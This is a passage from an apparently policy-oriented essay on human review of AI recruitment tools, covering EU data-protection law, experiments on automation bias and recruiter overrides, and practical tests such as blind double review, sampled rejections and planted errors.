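The usual legal reply is that a rejection is still solely automated if a recruiter only clicks through it, so the employer still has all its original duties to candidates and has also misinformed them. Lighter duties reward genuine review, which should help candidates more than an explanation would, because a reviewer might notice a mistake before the candidate is rejected. If employers had the same duties whether a person or the AI decided, they would have less reason to pay for those 39.5 hours.

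This is right about the law, but it assumes that someone finds out how the decision was made. The candidate has to rely on the employer's description of the process to know whether she has a right to an explanation. The Uber drivers established their right only after two rounds of litigation, and few people would go to court over an unsuccessful job application. *Pankki S* helps those who know to ask for the log, but an entry in the log doesn't by itself show that the review was meaningful, because a ten-second click also leaves one.

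The better approach is to give candidates the same information whether or not a person reviews the AI output, and to keep the other differences between the two kinds of use. Every rejected applicant would learn her score, the main reasons for it and whether a person read her application. An employer with genuine reviewers would still avoid the expensive duties, which are qualifying for an exception and running a review process, but it could no longer use a nominal reviewer to hide how the tool works. However, a candidate who receives a detailed explanation of her score may assume that it decided the outcome, so the employer would also have to explain how much the score counted. Article 86 of the AI Act partly adopts this approach.

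### The 2027 enforcement action

EU regulators will soon check some of these answers. The European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, a news item of 11 November 2026 mostly about other matters, gives details of their coordinated action on automated recruitment decisions. National authorities will examine how employers use automated candidate screening tools, with or without AI, focusing on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

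Authorities join voluntarily, so an employer's chances of hearing from one will depend on the country. The action will start during 2027, probably before the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools apply, and regulators will enforce the GDPR as it stands.

Because the action covers access requests, an authority can compare what an employer told a rejected candidate with what the employer's system recorded. Employers could make the same comparison first by drafting replies to access requests for 20 recently rejected candidates and checking every statement about human review against the log.

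## What studies show about people who review AI recommendations

When an employer promises candidates that a recruiter can invite low scorers and turn down high scorers, it is making a claim about how the recruiter behaves. She may have the authority to override the score but never use it, or she may use it and choose worse candidates than the tool would have.

Research points to four ways human review of AI recommendations can go wrong. Reviewers may show automation bias, which the AI Act warns about. They may follow advice only when it fits a bias they already have. They may put in less effort because they trust the tool, or override good advice and make the decision worse. An employer needs to know which problem it has, because the remedies conflict. Telling recruiters to trust the score less may reduce automation bias, but it will also lead them to override more good recommendations.

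### Biased recommendations about equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues from the University of Washington and Indiana University tested whether people correct a racially biased AI when they screen CVs. They recruited Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. The participants were members of the public, though many had some experience of hiring.

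In each scenario, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers wrote the CVs with ChatGPT and asked other people to rate them, so that the four good candidates were about equally qualified. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled each man's race.

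The researchers also simulated the AI's recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates. For severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants first chose without advice, then completed one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased scenario in random order. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

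| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who chose three of the four good candidates had to include at least one from each group. The 90% is therefore the share of scenarios in which White candidates got two of the three places, not their share of the places.

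Participants also had some reason to follow the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so participants needed some way to choose between them, and taking the AI's advice didn't lead to a worse choice. The experiment doesn't quite show automation bias in the strict sense, because the CVs contained no evidence that the recommendations were wrong.

The study shows that reviewers can pass on a bias that no single decision reveals. Recommending two White men for one job is unremarkable if both are good candidates. The pattern appears only across many vacancies, and each participant saw just one severely biased set. A recruiter who reads every file attentively has the same difficulty. Considering each case individually keeps a decision outside Article 22, but it is a poor way to detect this kind of discrimination.

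Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its influence. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. Noticing the bias seems to help somewhat. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach on bias for or against Turkish candidates in Germany, in which people relied less on the recommendations once they noticed the bias.

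*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who say they are sceptical of AI may accept inconsistent advice from it.

### Professionals who mostly ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from human resources and half from banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, seeing only the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

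The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers. Participants from human resources earned money for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right, so they had a reason to choose well, and the researchers could tell whether they had. (The bankers lent money in a similar game and earned what the borrower repaid.)

A third of the participants decided alone. The others also saw grades from one of two machine-learning models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left both out. Participants knew which model they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

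Even when the two applicants' overall grades were two points apart, participants chose the applicant the AI recommended only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Participants with an AI earned no more than those without one, though most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

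Yet this weak influence changed who got chosen, because small effects in the same direction add up over thousands of choices. Without an AI, participants favoured women. With the fair model, that preference disappeared, although a preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians. They were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, despite the warning. Participants therefore passed on the AI's bias even though they followed it too little to benefit from its accuracy. The European Commission (2025) concluded in a summary of the research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which seems right.

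These results differ from the American ones, where choices tracked the recommendations almost exactly. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. The European participants could see that one applicant had a better education or interview score than the other, and they had stated their own preferences before they started, so they had grounds for disagreeing with the AI. The American participants had to choose between equally qualified applicants. A recruiter with 850 applications faces both kinds of choice. She will probably trust her own judgment about an obviously strong or weak candidate and rely on the score when several candidates look much the same, which is often when the recommendation matters most.

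### Advice that fits the reviewer's own bias

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that reviewers followed advice selectively, overriding the fair model to favour the candidates they preferred and following the generic model more often when its advice matched their own views.

The researchers' results don't really support this conclusion. Participants who said they preferred men, for example, chose men more often, but such preferences had the same effect on choices whether people had the fair model, the generic model or no AI. If reviewers had been using the AI as cover for their biases, their preferences should have affected their choices more when they had an AI model. The researchers say this when they report the result, and the paper's abstract is consistent with the result rather than the conclusion.

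Wilson and colleagues didn't find selective following either. They measured how strongly participants associated race with status, using direct questions and a sorting test based on reaction times. Neither measure helped predict whom people chose. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant showed something like the reverse of selective following. Severe bias changed their choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Perhaps they recognised the familiar kind of bias and resisted it. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

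Evidence that people follow AI recommendations selectively comes mainly from outside hiring. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues, who found that public officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. Recruiters may well do the same, but the two largest hiring experiments described here don't show it.

### Less effort with a better tool

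*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, provides the best-known evidence that good tools make people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew how good each person was at maths.

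Recruiters in one experiment were randomly assigned either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before reviewing the 32 applications that counted.

Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to explain what he expected. A recruiter sees the AI's signal and works out the probability *P* that a candidate is good. She can then accept the more likely answer, or examine the application, which takes effort *C* and always gives the right answer. Examining it is worth the effort only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, for example, she examines candidates with a 10% to 90% chance of being good and accepts the AI's answer about the rest. A more accurate AI produces more extreme probabilities, so she examines fewer applications and misses more of the AI's remaining mistakes. In the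 model, decisions are perfect with either a useless AI or a perfect one, and worse with anything in between.

The recruiters' behaviour partly fitted this. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed the AI's advice more often. They were also less accurate on average, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that accounted for how confident recruiters were in each answer. The difference in the plain count of right and wrong decisions could have been due to chance.

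In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from his reading of the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time on their own, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear again in a repeat of the experiment, but he is more confident about the differences in time and effort. He also points out that the instructions described the better AI more warmly as well as giving a higher percentage, so nobody can tell which made recruiters relax.

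For simplicity, Dell'Acqua assumes in the model that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time on their own. Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would remain without this assumption. Still, more effort won't necessarily improve the result if a recruiter is less accurate than the tool and has no information that the tool lacks.

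Later field studies differ on how much effort reviewers make. In the trial of AI-led interviews described below, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But on a recruitment platform that gives recruiters an AI-written report on each interview, recruiters mostly didn't open the link to the video and transcript. The AI in the trial collected information but didn't recommend anyone, so its reviewers may have had to do more of the thinking.

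### Overrides that make decisions worse

Collins instead concludes from Dell'Acqua's experiment that the recruiters using the better AI, who had supposedly become inattentive, still overrode it far too often. That AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time, so they must have overturned at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. With the AI that was right 75% of the time, good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out.

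The classic study of overrides, by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), looked at 15 service-sector firms that introduced a job test. Managers could override the test by hiring someone it rated lower than another available applicant. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with worse hires on average, as measured by how long people stayed in the job. Length of stay is useful to an employer with high turnover, but it doesn't show how well people worked. Some of the exceptions may also have been good decisions, despite the average result.

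Later research has mostly found the same. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study lost money by ignoring the AI. In a 2020 study by Bo Cowgill, a machine-learning tool selected candidates from their CVs better than human reviewers did. It also raised interview rates for people with unconventional backgrounds, which is some evidence against the view that human review rescues such applicants.

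These comparisons favour the tool partly because of what the researchers measured. A model trained to predict maths scores or the number of correct sums has one clear target, and Dell'Acqua told his recruiters to ignore everything except mathematical ability. An employer usually wants several things, and a recruiter may depart from the score for a good reason that the measure of success doesn't include, such as needing someone who can start on Monday. But this doesn't justify overrides in general. If she thinks her overrides improve the result, her employer can check how the people she chose turned out.

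### Recruiters who improved on the AI

Recruiters seem to add value in some real hiring processes. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 suitable people for each vacancy. At the start of a search, software shows them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can examine or ignore.

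To compare women's and men's chances of being selected, the researchers divided the share of women in the database who made each list by the share of men who did. A ratio of 1 means equal chances. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. Among the people recruiters chose from the AI's list, it was 0.79. It was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and searched for themselves, and 0.85 overall when they examined the list and then searched for more candidates.

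Recruiters reduced the imbalance in the AI's recommendations but didn't remove it. The balance improved at each step, from the candidates they saw to those whose profiles they opened to those they contacted, which suggests that closer attention helped. It isn't clear how, since the search results hide names, photos and gender.

The advantage of combining recruiters and AI is less certain. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. The AI's top candidates were slightly more balanced in the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) than across all vacancies (0.70). The ratio also doesn't show who was best qualified. Kaya works at Jobindex, though the paper reports results unfavorable to the company's software.

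Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested whether AI helps recruiters find better candidates. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. Two authors are affiliated with micro1.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant either to a recruiter who saw the CV and an automated CV score or to one who also saw the AI's interview report. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. They passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because there were only 140 finalists.

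Recruiters with the report chose people whose CV scores were about 5.6 points lower on average. They departed from this automated score because they had better evidence, some of it about false claims. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV that the AI found no sign of. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether someone had a skill.

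Whether recruiters improve on an AI's score may depend less on how willing they are to disagree with it than on whether they have new evidence when they do. This may explain why overrides make decisions worse in some studies and better in others. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had little information that the AI lacked, so they were mostly replacing a better guess with a worse one. The micro1 recruiters knew something that the CV score didn't reflect.

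The second micro1 experiment also shows how a process can help some candidates while leaving others unreviewed. The platform invited 25,536 applicants to an AI interview, and 19,133 of them, about three-quarters, didn't complete it. Recruiters could have shortlisted these people but in practice considered only those who had finished. Not completing the interview therefore ruled applicants out, just as a low rank did for the 790 unread applicants in the earlier example. Finalists from the AI process passed more often than the other finalists, 54% against 34%, but there were only 35 in each group, and before adjustment for their characteristics the difference could have been due to chance.

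Reviewers can't correct mistakes about applicants who have dropped out, and those applicants aren't necessarily weak candidates. Aka and colleagues describe a field experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, in which requiring an AI-assessed interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to leave.

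The largest field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

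Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least 30 days, according to the study's 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). They were no less productive. Professional recruiters had predicted different results. The AI's interviews were more consistent and brought out more information relevant to hiring.

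These recruiters judged interviews rather than AI recommendations, so the experiment provides little evidence about automation bias. It does show that an employer can use AI heavily to collect evidence without having it recommend an outcome, which leaves people with real decisions to make.

### From experiments to recruiters at work

Only some of these studies used real recruiters, and they judged reviewers' choices in very different ways.

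| Study | Reviewers | Candidates | What counted as a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Invented, equally qualified | Equal treatment by race |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human resources and banking professionals | Real people described by six characteristics | Correct sums or money repaid; equal treatment |
| Dell'Acqua | Freelance recruiters | Profiles built from survey data | Maths ability |
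| Kaya and Bogers | Recruiters in their normal jobs | Real job-seekers | Equal treatment by gender |
| Aka and colleagues | Recruiters on a platform | Real applicants | Passing a blind interview |
| Jabarian and Henkel | A recruitment firm's recruiters | Real applicants | Offers, retention and productivity |

The direction of the online results probably carries over to recruiters at work, because recommendations also shifted the choices of the European professionals. The 90% figure probably doesn't. Real candidates are rarely equal, and a recruiter who hires someone unsuitable will hear about it from the manager. Wilson's participants received $8.65 whatever they chose, and in 15% of the original trials they picked the obviously unqualified candidate. (The researchers excluded those trials.)

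Other differences could make recruiters rely on AI recommendations more than the online participants did. Each participant made four decisions in one sitting, while a recruiter may make hundreds in a week under pressure to finish. A recruiter may also use the same tool for years and stop checking it. The researchers allowed about a minute for each qualified CV to match the pace of real screening, but a recruiter may give the eightieth CV of the day less attention than the first. Given the differences in both directions, recruiters might rely on the recommendations more or less than the participants did.

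Better field evidence will be hard to get. Researchers can't easily give real recruiters deliberately racist recommendations about real applicants, because applicants could miss out on jobs. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the American experiment, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that access to real-world hiring data is "almost impossible" to get. So the studies that test biased advice directly use artificial tasks, and studies with real applicants mostly measure other things.

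The tools have also improved since several of these experiments. As a tool gets more accurate, a recruiter has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to override a correct recommendation. Reviewers then need better evidence as well as more willingness to disagree.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, is an influential critic of human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms.

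He argues that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while research suggests that they mostly can't. He also argues that the requirement does harm because it makes a flawed tool look safe. An agency can point to the official who has the final say to justify a tool that it could not defend on its own merits. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

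Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies well to hiring. Employers already have a legal reason to add a nominal reviewer, and applicants value a human presence. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job-seekers to choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement influenced their choices more than any procedural feature offered, including explanations, appeals and independent bias audits. If candidates accept a tool more readily because a person is involved, an employer can win their trust by adding a reviewer who doesn't change any of the tool's decisions.

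One reply to Green is that the evidence is less negative than the argument requires. Recruiters at Jobindex made the AI's lists more balanced, and recruiters at micro1 found better candidates when they had better information. These results are a good answer to the claim that people can't improve on an algorithm. They are a weaker answer to Green's main worry, because the studies don't show that reviewers reliably catch a tool's errors, and the Jobindex recruiters left much of the imbalance in place.

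Others reply that oversight isn't only about accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects it with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. Reuben Binns has argued that individual justice requires someone to judge a case on its own merits, which an algorithm can't do because it can only generalise from other cases. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues don't want to remove people from hiring, because people are flexible and can take moral responsibility. On this view, a candidate is owed a decision by someone who has thought about her, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

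Binns's argument about individual justice is serious, but it supports human review only when the reviewer thinks about the candidate. A recruiter who glances at a red label for ten seconds hasn't done that, and she hasn't earned the responsibility her employer assigns to her. Green could accept Binns's argument in full and still object to most of the reviewers the ICO describes.

The most practical argument for requiring human review is that employers would still use the tools without it. An employer with a bad ranking tool and no duty to involve a person would probably use it to reject candidates directly. A required reviewer might at least notice a mistake in a candidate's case, and a regulator would have someone to question.

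Green wants to move the burden of oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution, rather than leave algorithms unsupervised. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine that justification and approve or reject it.

Private employers don't answer to voters, so the public vote has no obvious equivalent in hiring, but the demand for evidence is easy to apply there. Regulators already ask whether a reviewer has the time, authority and information to change a decision. Green would also ask whether the reviewer improves decisions, which could remain unknown even if a recruiter met all the regulators' criteria.

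## Setting up a human review and testing whether it works

An employer that wants a recruiter to read all 850 ranked applications must decide how she will work before she starts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This standard is stricter than the legal criteria for reviewers, and an employer can only find out whether it has met it by testing. Few researchers have compared review designs in hiring, so most of the numbers come from other tasks, such as judging mock criminal cases or revising student proposals.

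### Who reviews, and how fast

The reviewer needs to know the job, but seniority doesn't reliably predict who will catch mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate. Kaya and Bogers point out that in Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when both groups had the better AI.

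A second reviewer may catch what the first one misses. She can check her colleague's decision, which is quick but exposes her to the colleague's opinion, or decide independently, which doubles the reading time from 42.5 hours to 85 at three minutes per application. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, calls for independent review by more than one person when a decision has serious effects. An employer that can't do this for every applicant could have the second recruiter read a random sample, plus every case in which the first disagreed with the tool. Without the random sample, only disagreements would be checked, and the first recruiter would learn that agreeing with the tool is less trouble.

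Under the checklist, employers should also set a maximum workload per shift, and reviewers should do nothing else while reviewing. The checklist doesn't give a maximum, but an employer can find one by timing recruiters on 30 applications without scores and setting the quota at that pace. If they take three minutes per application, the quota is 20 an hour. Recruiters don't usually read everything in full, though. At Jobindex, they saw an average of 106 CVs in their search results for each vacancy and clicked on about 24. An employer that plans for 850 full readings without adding staff will probably get less thorough reviews.

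Managers can also ruin a sensible quota by rewarding speed. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

### Judging before seeing the score

If the recruiter sees 0.43 before she reads the CV, the score can act as an anchor, a starting point from which she adjusts too little. The usual remedy is to hide the score until she has recorded her own judgment.

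Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this on 150 members of the public in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A simulated AI also gave a rating, which fitted the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants made their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating, and the rest did so afterwards. Everyone also had to confirm or change the AI's rating.

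| Correct answers | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant's own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: participant's own judgment, both cases correct | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's errors only until they saw its answer. Many then abandoned a correct judgment, leaving a nine-point difference that could have been due to chance. When the AI was right, the people who judged first did worse because they had no help. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, confirmed that judging first helped when the AI was wrong. The disadvantage when the AI was right was no longer statistically significant.

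An employer that uses this design should therefore save the recruiter's first judgment and let her change it only if she gives a reason. Just asking her to think first, then showing her a score and a "confirm" button, may achieve very little.

Other trials have had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredients to replace in a meal. It compared ordinary explanations with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them least, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing designs also reduced reliance on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites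 a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Employers should give this failure more weight than the earlier success, because predicting how a person will behave is closer to hiring than choosing ingredients is.

Having the recruiter judge each application before she sees its score also loses most of the time the tool was meant to save, because she has to read every application as if there were no score, and the tool becomes a second opinion. Hiding the scores for only a random fifth of the applications, 170 in this case, takes less time and at least gives the employer a regular measure of how much the scores change the recruiter's decisions.

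### What to show beside the score

An explanation can make a wrong score more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. But *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

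For a recruiter, that means an explanation she can check against the application in a few seconds, such as "no experience of managing staff found" with a link to the employment history, rather than "limited leadership potential", which she can't check. With the link, she would have noticed that the tool had ignored Ms Novak's four years as a head nurse.

Withholding part of an AI's explanation to make people think seems less effective than giving them the full explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

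The employer should also tell the recruiter how often the tool is wrong, using a label like "wrong about 15 applicants in 100" rather than "85% accurate". Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people doing a medical task the same information in terms of either accuracy or risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error did more to protect them from the AI's bias. The EDPS says that even colours can push a reviewer towards a hasty decision, which is a reason to replace the red, amber and green labels with a plain number.

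### Covering the low-ranked candidates

Human review has to cover every candidate, but the ICO often found that it did not. A recruiter who reads applications in order of rank reaches the low scorers at the end of the week, when she has less attention left. Shuffling the applications spreads the effects of her fatigue evenly across candidates without adding reading time, though she will find the strongest candidates later.

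If there are too many applications to read, the employer should pay for more recruiters or automate openly. Reviewers should not go through low scorers' applications faster, since the review was supposed to make a difference for those applicants.

### Reasons, penalties and training

A short written reason takes perhaps 30 seconds, or about seven hours for 850 applications. The best evidence that this is worth the time comes from a study of students. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave a data science class eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. In the main comparison of 129 students, those who only chose which suggestions to accept adopted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each choice adopted 41%. Giving reasons didn't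 lead students to reject more of the sound suggestions. They accepted 86% of them, against 81% in the other group.

Many of the reasons the students gave were superficial, so requiring reasons seems to help even when they are poor. But each student made only eight decisions, and nobody knows whether the effect would last over the hundreds a recruiter might make. They also had to justify both acceptances and rejections, so disagreeing took no more effort than agreeing.

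Penalizing a recruiter for overrides, for example by having her manager question each one, discourages her from using the authority she has on paper. Rewarding overrides would be just as bad. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as one performance measure, but a recruiter with a target of 5% could meet it by overturning sound recommendations. A better measure would be whether a colleague who reads the same files agrees with her decisions. When she does miss something, the checklist recommends looking for the cause in the process rather than for someone to blame.

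Training is inexpensive, but the evidence that it works is modest. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real cases in which the tool failed, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, a sorting task, on race and status before they screened CVs. This made them up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the job's racial stereotype. The effect is small compared with that of the biased recommendations in the same experiment, and it may not last until the next vacancy.

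### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that the reviewer changes, is the easiest thing to measure about a review. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers in Spain followed VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

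Both figures suggest deference but don't prove it, because an official doing her job would also usually agree with a good system. RisCanvi gives more reason for concern, because only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend, and the software doesn't show officials that figure. But many of the agreements may concern prisoners it classed as low risk, so even this doesn't prove deference.

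Three employers could each have 1,000 recommendations and an override rate of 3%, with very different results:

| | Tool's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct recommendations she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewer | 40 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 25 | 5 | 180 |
| Good tool, erratic reviewer | 40 | 2 | 28 | 66 |

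A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The tool may be making bad recommendations, in which case the employer should stop using it, or the recruiter may be overturning good ones.

The override rate is more useful when the employer breaks it down. If one recruiter overrides 1% of recommendations and her colleague overrides 12% of a similar batch, at least one of them needs a closer look. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the tool more for some groups of candidates, types of job or levels of confidence. An employer may find, for example, that its recruiters override low scores more often for men than for women.

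### Blind reviews, rejected files and time logs

In a blind double review, a second recruiter decides the same applications without seeing the scores or the first recruiter's decisions. Raw agreement between them is almost meaningless in hiring. If each invites 12 of 850 applicants at random, they will still agree on about 97% of the applications, because each rejects nearly everyone. A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

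kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If six names appear on both lists of 12, raw agreement is 98.6%, but kappa is only about 0.49. The employer can then compare each list with the tool's top 12 in the same way. If the first recruiter's list shares 11 names with the tool's, but her colleague's list shares only six with either, the first recruiter is probably following the score. Comparing two recruiters who both work blind would show how much people normally disagree about these candidates.

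The employer can estimate how many good candidates the process loses by having someone review a sample of rejected applications. The employer could draw 100 of the 790 low-ranked applications at random, mix in 20 high-ranked ones so that the reviewer can't assume they are all rejects, and hide the scores. Reviewing them takes six hours. If the reviewer would interview five of the 100, the best estimate is that about 40 of the 790 deserved an interview. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the sample, runs from about 2% to 11%, or from 17 to 88 people. If the reviewer would interview none of the 100, some of the 790 might still have deserved an interview, with an upper limit of about 3%, or 24 people.

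The employer should do this before it fills the interview slots, so that the five can still benefit. The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. An employer that samples unevenly in this way has to weight the results before it estimates the total. The checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example, and the sample should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

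Time logs are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can quickly expose a nominal review. If a recruiter rejected 790 people in four hours, she spent an average of about 18 seconds on each. The employer should also compare the times for high and low scorers, and for the first and last hours of the day, because an average can hide these differences. Logs can't prove that a review was good, because an application may stay open on the screen while the recruiter does something else.

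### Planting errors

In a planted-error test, the employer gives reviewers files with recommendations it already knows are wrong. The EDPS describes a similar practice at airports called Threat Image Projection. The software adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information.

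An employer might write 200 fictional applications, give 40 of them a wrong recommendation and 160 a right one, and mix them into the recruiter's ordinary work over several weeks. The recruiter should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. The employer should remove the fictional applicants before anyone assigns interview slots.

The wrong recommendations should resemble mistakes the tool could make. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested screening tools with CVs that didn't match the job and CVs manipulated with keywords, and both would work here if the employer gives them high scores. The employer also needs good candidates with low scores, such as another head nurse whose management experience the tool missed. The test should include omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems look for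 them. The seven errors that no system found were all pieces of information that Litvak had deleted.

If the recruiters catch 12 of the 40 errors, their detection rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. That interval is too wide to show whether a new design has raised detection from 30% to 40%. With 160 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to between 23% and 38%, but the employer would have to write hundreds of convincing applications.

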